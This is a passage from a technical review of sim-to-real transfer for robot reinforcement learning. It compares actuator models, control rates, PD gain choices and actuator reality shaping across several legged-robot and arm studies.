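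Damping grows with speed, but friction of constant size matters most when a joint is barely moving. Conventional randomization often omits this friction. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem on Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot. They first randomized armature, damping, position gain and motor strength. The resulting policy could walk backward on the real robot but fell when walking forward.

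The team then recorded the robot walking backward and trained an actuator network on those recordings. A new policy trained with the network walked forward on flat ground, somewhat unsteadily, but couldn't climb stairs.

Saturn Lite's lower-leg motor had a measured friction of 0.44 Nm, about nine times that of the corresponding motor in a Unitree Go1. Removing the sealing rings used for waterproofing reduced the friction by 70%. Hu and colleagues call it static friction, but their model uses the same constant value whether or not the joint is moving.

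The measured friction was only about 1% of the motor's maximum torque. At a stiffness of 50 Nm/rad, it would hold a joint still until the target was half a degree away. It seems surprising that so little friction could stop a robot from walking forward. However, the team measured the motors without a load, and Kovalev and colleagues note that friction in a drive changes with load, so the friction under a 32 kg robot may have been considerably larger.

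Putting the measured friction into the simulator didn't work. Early in training, a policy issues small, nearly random commands, and the friction absorbed them, so the simulated robot never learned to move. Adding friction gradually to a trained policy produced severe jitter on the hardware. The team finally drew the friction at random between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so training included some easy cases with almost no friction. The resulting policy walked steadily and climbed stairs on the real robot.

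This is good evidence that friction belongs in a small motor model, but weaker evidence against networks. The network was trained only on backward walking on flat ground. Hu and colleagues suspect this caused the failure, but they didn't train another network on more varied motion. They also don't explain how they measured joint torque. If they estimated it from motor current, the network would not have accounted for the friction between the motor and the leg. The study describes how the robot moved but gives no success rates.

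### When one number per joint is not enough

Some legs need more than a separate set of numbers for each joint. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* describes a quadruped whose lower legs move through a linkage. The rotor of the motor that drives the linkage turns when either the hip or the knee angle changes. If the two motors have inertias J₁ and J₂ at the joint, the inertia matrix for the hip and knee angles is

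| | Hip | Knee |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | J₁ + J₂ | J₂ |
| Knee | J₂ | J₂ |

A simulator that gives each joint its own armature sets only the diagonal inertia terms, J₁ for the hip and J₂ for the knee. It leaves out the coupling, so accelerating one joint doesn't exert the extra torque on the other that this coupling would produce. In a typical walking posture, the coupling inertia the team identified for the whole leg was ten times the value in the uncorrected model.

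Correcting the inertia and damping reduced the difference between simulated and real velocities from 17.3% to 9.9% when the robot walked in a circle. The team also tried to cover the missing terms by randomizing the legs' inertia by up to 50% and their mass by up to 30%. Scaling these values can't add a coupling that the model lacks, and the difference grew to 21.5%.

A further test showed that a motor model can match a robot's motion and still get the contact forces wrong. When the robot rocked back and forth in place, every version of the simulator predicted its pitch rate to within 5% of the measured range. But the uncorrected version had an error of 27.1 N in the force under one foot, compared with about 10 N for the corrected versions. Bjelonic and colleagues fit only joint angles, so their close match in the air doesn't guarantee correct forces on the ground.

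### Does the network help, or the data?

Kovalev and colleagues compared small models with networks on the same motor, a servo with a 210:1 gearbox. They attached a metal bar to it, sent varied position commands and recorded the motion 500 times a second. Each training recording lasted 40 seconds, and they used a separate 10-second recording for testing.

The team used a differentiable simulator. Besides computing the next state, such a simulator can calculate how that state would change if each parameter changed slightly. If L is the average squared difference between the simulated and recorded angles, the fit can repeat the update

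z ← z − η · ∂L/∂z

where z stands for the parameters and η sets the size of each step. The team used Adam, a refinement of this rule that adjusts the step sizes automatically. To keep small errors from piling up, it fitted segments of only three time steps and restarted each from a measured state. Like the method of Schneider and colleagues, this one needs no torque sensor.

For comparison, the team trained a network the traditional way, on torques measured with a special test stand. The table gives each model's average joint-angle error on the test recording, in thousandths of a radian.

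| Model | Fitted to | Parameters | Error (mrad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Steady torque on a test stand | 8,705 | 14.20 |
| PD gains and armature, found by gradients | Recorded motion | 3 | 8.73 |
| PD gains and armature, found by evolutionary search | Recorded motion | 3 | 8.73 |
| Network | Recorded motion | 1,217 | 7.54 |
| Network that corrects the position command | Recorded motion | about 1,200 | 7.17 |

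The study's headline result is a drop from 14.20 to 7.54 mrad, and both figures are for networks. A model with three parameters achieved 82% of that improvement, so most of the gain came from fitting the model to moving joints instead of steady torques. The test stand's shaft repeatedly broke under high braking torque, so the team limited the load and collected little data at low speed and high torque.

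The network's remaining advantage over the three-parameter model is 1.2 mrad, or 0.07 degrees. Both models' errors varied by several times that amount, and the test used only one recording. The network was also more sensitive to the fitting procedure. Its error rose to 25.5 mrad with two-step segments, while the three-parameter model's error stayed below 10 mrad for every segment length.

Gradients gave no advantage on the small model either. Evolutionary search found an equally good fit in the same time, about a minute and a half. Gradients become useful when a model has many parameters, as the network does, and they fitted it in two minutes.

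None of these models received any history, so they couldn't learn a delay, which may account for part of the remaining error. When the team let the optimizer choose a separate torque for every time step, the error fell to 2.86 mrad, which shows that the simulator could reproduce the motion more closely with the right torques.

In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues trained policies for a robot that plays Klask, a table game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board. A policy trained with ideal PD control and domain randomization failed immediately on the hardware because the motors couldn't execute its commands. The team then recorded 12.5 minutes of motion and trained a network to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps (a fifth of a second). A policy trained with that network worked on the robot without domain randomization.

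The comparison shows that the ideal motor was inadequate, but the team doesn't report testing a small model with a fitted delay and torque-speed limit. The team says these are the main effects the network learned, so a few parameters might have been enough. The network also doesn't account for the striker trailing its magnet by about 4 mm during changes of direction, which contributes to the robot's missed shots.

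The best case for a network comes from robots whose dynamics change during use. In *TAM*, Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026) kept the simulator idealized and put a network on the real robot arm. The network uses the last 12 seconds of motion to adjust the torque commands so that the real arm moves like the idealized one. The team compared it with online system identification, which estimates the arm's physical parameters while the arm is running.

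| Task on the real arm | No correction | Online identification | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, success rate | 47.6% | 57.1% | 76.2% |
| Flipping a cube, success rate | 50.0% | 34.0% | 72.0% |
| Balancing a ball, goals reached in 15 s | 8.8 | 13.1 | 13.6 |

Cube flipping went worse with online identification than with no correction. But estimating parameters during a task is harder than estimating them once in a controlled setup, as Bjelonic and colleagues did. The network also needs direct access to the motors' torque commands, which many cheaper servos don't provide.

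### Data, sensors and finding mistakes

The table compares the methods, including the original ANYmal network from 2019, by what they require and how they performed outside their own data.

| Model | Data | Measurements | Outside the fitted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint parameters (Bjelonic and colleagues) | About 20 s in the air | Joint angles | Worked at new gains and on the ground |
| Three parameters (Kovalev and colleagues) | 40 s recordings of one motor | Joint angles and velocities | Similar motion only |
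| ANYmal network, 2019 | Under 4 min | Joint motion and torque | Torque error rose by about 30% under trained policies |
| Saturn Lite network (Hu and colleagues) | Backward walking on flat ground | Joint motion and torque | Walked forward but failed on stairs |
| Klask network (Ramachandran and colleagues) | 12.5 min | Velocities and commands | Policy stayed within the recorded speeds |

Ramachandran and colleagues recorded speeds of up to 0.7 m/s but limited the policy's commands to 0.4 m/s. This is a simple way to keep a policy within the range of speeds in a network's training data, but it doesn't prevent unfamiliar sequences of commands.

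A small model is easier to check because an engineer can compare its values with a data sheet or a bench test. Such a comparison revealed the fourfold error in TYTAN's armature, which led the team to find the heavy thigh. A network's weights can't be checked this way, so engineers can find its errors only by comparing its predictions with new measurements, which have to include the motions that the policy uses.

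For an electric robot with known gains, it therefore makes sense to fit the joint parameters and delay first. If the remaining error follows a clear pattern, such as varying with load or recent motion, a network may be worth the extra data.

### Can a policy exploit a motor model's mistakes?

In the joint equation of Bjelonic and colleagues, damping and friction remove energy at the rate

d · q̇² + f · |q̇|

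The power lost to damping and friction can't be negative as long as the coefficients d and f aren't. The policy can put energy into the joint only through the PD torque, so it can't gain energy from the gearbox. An ordinary learned network doesn't guarantee this, as the oscillations seen in simulation with some early ANYmal networks suggest.

None of the studies compared here shows a policy earning extra reward from a network's error, and none looked for one. The closest candidate is the Saturn Lite policy trained with an actuator network, which broke down when Hu and colleagues ran it in a second simulator. But that simulator had different joint dynamics, and the policy could walk on the real robot, so the mismatch between simulators explains the breakdown at least as well as exploitation of the network's error does.

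A direct test would be to train two networks on separate recordings from the same robot, train a policy with one and run it with the other. If the policy's score fell sharply, it would depend on details that the recordings don't support. Retraining with the second network would show whether those details had raised the achievable score.

Small models have a different weakness because a policy can exploit whatever they leave out. Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run and reached about 4 m/s in simulation, but the real robot peaked near 3 m/s because its battery could supply no more than 32 A. The fitted joint parameters don't include this limit, so some of the simulated speed may have come from current that the real battery couldn't deliver. The team didn't test this by retraining the policy with the limit. The cause was easy to identify, since the recorded battery current leveled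 off at exactly 32 A.

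## Slower policies, softer gains and reshaped motors

A designer who can't model the motor accurately can keep the simulated motor simple and change the controller so that the simulator's errors matter less. One of the simplest changes is to make the policy act less often.

### Walking with eight commands a second

In *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*, Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022) trained policies to control ANYmal C at rates from 5 to 200 Hz. Each policy sends target angles, and a PD controller at each joint tracks them between updates.

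A policy that holds every command for 100 ms can reverse it at most ten times a second, so its commands can't oscillate faster than 5 Hz, even if chattering at 50 Hz would earn more reward. The motor also has more time to respond. With the 10 ms first-order lag from the first section, torque covers 95% of a change in 30 ms, well before the next command. At 200 Hz, the next command comes after 5 ms, when torque has covered only 39%.

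Latency matters less at low control rates for a similar reason. Because the policy holds each command until the next, the reading behind the current command is on average half a step old, even without latency. At 10 Hz that is 50 ms, so an unmodeled delay of 15 ms makes the reading 30% older than in training. At 200 Hz the same delay raises the average age from 2.5 to 17.5 ms, a factor of seven. The slow policy has a longer total delay, but most of that delay was present in training because simulators reproduce the interval between commands correctly.

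To compare the rates fairly, the team adjusted the discount factor γ for each rate so that a reward three seconds away always counted half as much as an immediate one. They then added delay in simulation until each policy failed.

| Policy rate | Time between commands | Longest tolerated delay | Delay in policy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 200 ms | 90 ms | 0.45 |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 90 ms | 0.9 |
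| 25 Hz | 40 ms | 65 ms | 1.6 |
| 50 Hz | 20 ms | 50 ms | 2.5 |
| 100 Hz | 10 ms | 30 ms | 3 |
| 200 Hz | 5 ms | 20 ms | 4 |

The slower policies tolerate longer delays, but not in proportion to their control steps. The control step is 20 times as long at 10 Hz as at 200 Hz, while the tolerated delay is only 4.5 times as long. As with the two policies in *LoComposition*, gait may explain part of the difference, since the slower policies kept each foot on the ground and in the air for longer.

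On the real robot, the 200 Hz policy made the joints vibrate. The vibration lessened at lower rates, and the team recorded none at 25 Hz or below. With a policy running at only 8 Hz, the robot walked at about 1.5 m/s. It also crossed railway sleepers and went up and down steps using another 8 Hz policy that also received a map of the terrain.

Gangapurwala and colleagues conclude that slow policies may not need an actuator model. They trained their main policies with an actuator network, but without randomized dynamics. Policies trained without the network also walked stably on the robot, but less smoothly, though the paper gives no measurements of the difference. Still, this result contrasts sharply with that of the 2019 policy trained with an ideal motor.

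Both the policy rate and the joint controller gains had changed since 2019. Stiffness had risen from 50 to 80 Nm/rad and damping from 0.1 to 2 Nm·s/rad. For the frictionless example joint from the Minitaur section, these changes raise the delay margin from 2 to 21 ms. The extra damping may therefore have helped as much as the slower policy rate. But the 200 Hz policy still vibrated with the newer gains, so damping alone was not enough.

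### What a slow policy no longer needs to know

The team explains this by comparing a slow policy to a planner. The slow policy sets a target posture and the joints settle there before the next reading, so that reading depends little on how the motors behaved on the way. A fast policy takes its next reading while the joints are still moving, so it has to learn the motor's dynamics.

Tests that gave policies past joint readings support this. On simulated stairs, a 200 Hz policy succeeded in 52% of runs without past readings and 88% with four of them. A 10 Hz policy improved only from 86% to 92%. With both past readings and randomized dynamics, the two policies performed about equally, at 95% and 94%. A fast policy can therefore work as well as a slow one, but it relies more on these additions.

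But the joints don't fully settle between commands. With the newer gains, the example joint's swings are still about 37% of their initial size after 100 ms and 14% after 200 ms. Gangapurwala and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may have to adapt to a poorly damped joint even at a low rate.

The drawback of running a policy less often is slower reactions. At 10 Hz, the policy may not respond to a push for almost 100 ms, although the joint controllers keep working in the meantime. At 8 Hz and 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 19 cm between commands. With the 5 Hz policy, the real robot could walk only slowly and couldn't recover once it became unstable. On rough simulated ground, the 8 Hz policy did worse than the 10 Hz one because it reacted too slowly, while the 25 Hz policy was both robust and quick to react.

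The best rate also depends on the movement. Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal's getting-up policy at 20 Hz and found that it performed identically when they ran it at 100 Hz. They chose 100 Hz because the robot made less noise. They expected faster movements such as walking to need a much higher rate, but the 8 Hz result weakens that expectation.

### How low stiffness softens a command

A PD controller multiplies a sudden change in the target angle by the stiffness kp. If the target jumps by 0.1 rad, the controller immediately commands another 50 Nm at a stiffness of 500 Nm/rad, but only 5 Nm at 50 Nm/rad. Torque caused by noise in the policy's commands shrinks by the same factor.

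At low stiffness, the target acts more like a torque command than a position the joint will reach. The torque falls as the joint approaches the target, even without a new command, and damping slows the motion.

A policy can cancel this softness by moving its targets further. Bronars, Park and Agrawal showed this in *Tune to Learn* with two policies for a simulated robot arm, one rewarded for holding its position against random pushes and the other for yielding smoothly. The first arm's joint controllers had 1/32 the stiffness of the second's, yet it resisted pushes about five times as strongly.

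Soft gains therefore don't guarantee a soft robot. Gains also don't determine whether a policy can learn the task in simulation. The team found successful policies at all four extremes of stiffness and damping on seven tasks, including reaching with a Franka Research 3 arm, walking with a Unitree G1 and turning a cube with a robot hand. They had to retune the training for each setting, especially how far the policy's output moved the target. Because policies can succeed in simulation with such different gains, a designer may not notice there that some gains will work badly on hardware.

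### Forty-nine settings on a real arm

To measure transfer, Bronars and her colleagues tested 49 combinations of stiffness and damping on a real Franka arm. For each, they recorded the arm following a slow sine wave for four seconds and used CMA-ES to fit the simulated joints to the recording. They then trained policies in the fitted simulator to reach given joint angles or hand positions, and ran each setting 30 times on the real arm.

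The worst region combined high stiffness with overdamping (enough damping for a joint to approach its target without overshooting). The table gives the average difference between simulated and real motion, measured as a sum of squared errors in joint angle and velocity.

| Task | Stiff and overdamped gains | All other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching joint angles | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Reaching joint angles, with domain randomization | 0.060 | 0.018 |
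| Reaching hand positions | 0.198 | 0.123 |

The main failure was high-frequency oscillation, and varying the simulator's parameters by up to 10% in training did not remove it. The joint controllers were stable under smooth commands and oscillated only when a policy was reacting to the arm's motion.

This looks more like a mismatch between the simulation and the real arm than exploitation of the simulator. The arm's software limits changes in torque to 990 Nm/s, so a reversal from +10 to −10 Nm takes about 20 ms, which is a full step for a 50 Hz policy. The team favored training settings whose policies rarely exceeded this limit in simulation, so the policies are less likely to have depended on instant reversals. With stiff, overdamped gains, the policies also received readings on the real arm that would have been very unlikely in simulation.

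The simulator fitted the recordings best at the gains that transferred worst, with less than a tenth of the error at other settings. A stiff controller makes the joint follow a slow sine wave almost regardless of friction or flexibility in the drive, so the fit is good. But the recording contains little information about the fast dynamics that matter once a policy starts to react.

*Tune to Learn* also gives a formula for how random command errors spread a joint's position:

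Var(δq) = σ² · kp / (2 · kd)

Here δq is the position error and σ² measures the strength of the random errors in the target. Lower stiffness and higher damping both reduce the spread. In behavior cloning, where a policy learns by copying demonstrations, the team got the best results with low stiffness and high damping, which fits the formula.

The formula can't explain the transfer results, because on the real arm more damping made the errors larger. It also gives the two joints in the Minitaur section the same sensitivity, since 50/2 and 500/20 are the same ratio, although the stiff joint tolerates much less delay. The formula assumes that command errors are independent of the arm's motion, but a policy running on a robot responds to that motion. The team suspects the feedback loop described in the first section, in which a stiff controller amplifies the policy's reactions.

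Slower policies helped here too. The team retrained the policies at several rates and counted the runs in which the arm was still shaking during the last two seconds. Across all the gains, the share of such runs fell from 21.8% at 100 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the largest drop between 50 and 20 Hz.

These transfer results all come from one arm and two reaching tasks. The simulator updated its physics at 100 Hz, while the real joint controller ran at 1,000 Hz. The team acknowledges that this mismatch contributed to the gap between simulation and hardware. It may have affected stiff gains most because they produce the fastest motion.

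### When a robot needs stiff joints

Some evidence from walking robots supports softer gains. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, found that sensor noise made the robot unstable at foot contact when the ankle gains were high. Lowering those gains made the real robot more tolerant of uneven terrain and modeling errors. Soft gains aren't sufficient, though, since the 2019 ANYmal policy with the ideal motor failed at a stiffness of only 50 Nm/rad.

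Heavy robots may also need more stiffness. To hold 100 Nm against gravity, a humanoid's knee with a stiffness of 50 Nm/rad needs a target 2 rad from its actual position, compared with 0.2 rad at 500 Nm/rad. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) argues that in large humanoids, high gains slow learning because the random commands of early training hit the torque limits, while low gains make learning easier but transfer poorly.

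The results on the Franka arm seem to contradict this because the arm compensates for its own weight separately, so its PD controllers don't have to carry it. Whether a gain is soft also depends on the joint's load and inertia. A designer can start with the lowest stiffness that supports the robot and lets it follow commands well enough, then check on hardware whether the whole control loop is stable.

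### Making the real motor behave like the simulated one

Yamamori and colleagues keep the simulated joint simple and make the real joint behave like it, an approach they call actuator reality shaping. Son and colleagues had the same aim when they used a network for a robot arm, but Yamamori and colleagues use a conventional controller with fixed gains.

The controller calculates how the simulated joint would respond to the policy's target angle q*:

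I · q̈_ref = kp · (q* − q_ref) − D · q̇_ref

The angle q_ref is the reference that the real joint has to follow. In simplified form, the torque is

τ = J · q̈_ref + d · q̇_ref + K(q_ref − q) − τ̂_d

The first two terms are the feedforward part, which uses the estimated inertia J and damping d of the real joint to calculate the torque that should produce the reference motion. The third is the feedback part, a PID controller K that corrects the remaining error. Engineers call this a two-degree-of-freedom controller because they can design the two parts separately.

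The last term comes from a disturbance observer. It compares the commanded torque with the torque that would produce the measured motion, treats the difference as friction or an outside load, and cancels it. A low-pass filter keeps sensor noise out of the estimate. For position control, the actual system uses an outer loop that sets a velocity and an inner loop that produces it. The controller runs at 500 Hz on the motor's drive.

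If the real joint's response differs from the estimated one by a fraction ΔP, feedback reduces the resulting error to about

ΔP / (1 + P·K)

where P is the real joint's response to torque and K is the feedback controller's response to error. A model error of 50% shrinks to 5% if P·K is 9, but remains at 50% where P·K is close to zero. That product falls at high frequencies, so feedback can only hide the real motor's behavior for movements that are slow enough.

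### Results on one joint and a seven-jointed arm

The team first made a single servo follow a sine wave with an amplitude of 20 degrees and a period of 2.5 seconds. They then had a seven-joint arm trace a figure eight under a policy trained in simulation. The table gives the average distance from the simulated motion over five runs.

| Controller on the real motors | Single joint (rad) | Tip of the arm (mm) |
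|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 0.049 | 37 |
| Tuned PD controller | 0.033 | 4.7 |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.0026 | 2.6 |
| The same with disturbance observer | 0.0018 | 1.3 |

In the single-joint comparison, the factory controller is designed to follow the target q*, but the score measures distance from the slower reference q_ref. With the published settings, a controller that followed the target perfectly would still be 0.063 rad from the reference on average, which is worse than the factory controller's score. Much of the 96% improvement over the factory controller may therefore come from matching the simulated joint's lag rather than from more accurate movement.

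This policy needs motors that match that lag because it trained with it. A designer could instead put the factory controller's faster response into the simulator and retrain. The team didn't compare its method with a simulator that used identified motor parameters, the approach Bjelonic and colleagues would recommend. It tried ASAP, which learns corrections to the policy's actions from real recordings. ASAP reduced the error, but its large corrections destabilized training, and the result was not much better than with the factory controller.

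The arm is a stronger test because a policy trained in simulation controlled it. The disturbance observer halved the error at the arm's tip, and the complete method reduced that error by 72% compared with the tuned PD controller.

Yamamori and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a wheeled-legged robot that climbed a slope and a humanoid that walked forward, but they didn't test a comparison controller on either robot. The humanoid's training also randomized joint stiffness between 80 and 500, while the published stiffness of its reference model is 50 Nm/rad, so a precise match between the simulated and real joints can't explain its success.

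### What no controller can hide

If sensing, computing and the bus delay a command by 15 ms, the drive can at best reproduce the simulated motion 15 ms late. Actuator reality shaping starts only when the target reaches the drive, so the designer still has to include those earlier delays in the simulator. Delay inside the drive's feedback loop also limits how strongly the controller can correct errors, for the same reason it limits kp and kd.

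A controller also cannot produce more torque than the motor can deliver. For the humanoid's motors, the estimated real inertia is about 1.5 times the simulated value. If the target jumps by 0.1 rad, the simulated joint accelerates with 5 Nm, and the real one needs about 7.6 Nm to match it. The drive caps the current at a fixed limit, and if the joint needs more, it falls behind the reference. A policy trained without that limit could still learn to depend on torque the motor cannot deliver. It could also chatter, because the feedforward torque jumps whenever the target does.

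The reference therefore has to be slow enough for the hardware to follow. Yamamori and colleagues state this condition, but their single-joint test barely approaches the hardware's limit. The test used a 0.4 Hz sine wave, and the reference model's natural frequency was about 2.8 Hz. That model takes 0.27 seconds to cover 95% of the distance to a fixed target, slightly longer than a full stride of KAIST Hound at top speed. A faster reference would suit a running robot better but would require more torque and a faster feedback loop.

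Outside forces cause a less obvious mismatch between the simulated and real joints. A simulated joint with the arm's stiffness of 30 Nm/rad yields by 0.1 rad under a steady push of 3 Nm. In the real arm, the drive's reference depends only on the policy's target, so the controller counteracts the push as a disturbance. The real joint may therefore be stiffer on contact than the one the policy trained with, a difference that tracing a figure eight does not test.

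The method also assumes that each joint's inertia is constant. This is reasonable for the team's gearboxes, which have ratios of up to about 502:1, because the rotor's inertia is much larger than the moving limb's. In the low-geared motors of most newer legged robots, the limb's inertia matters more and changes with posture. Yamamori and colleagues suggest a controller that adapts to these changes, but they haven't tested one.
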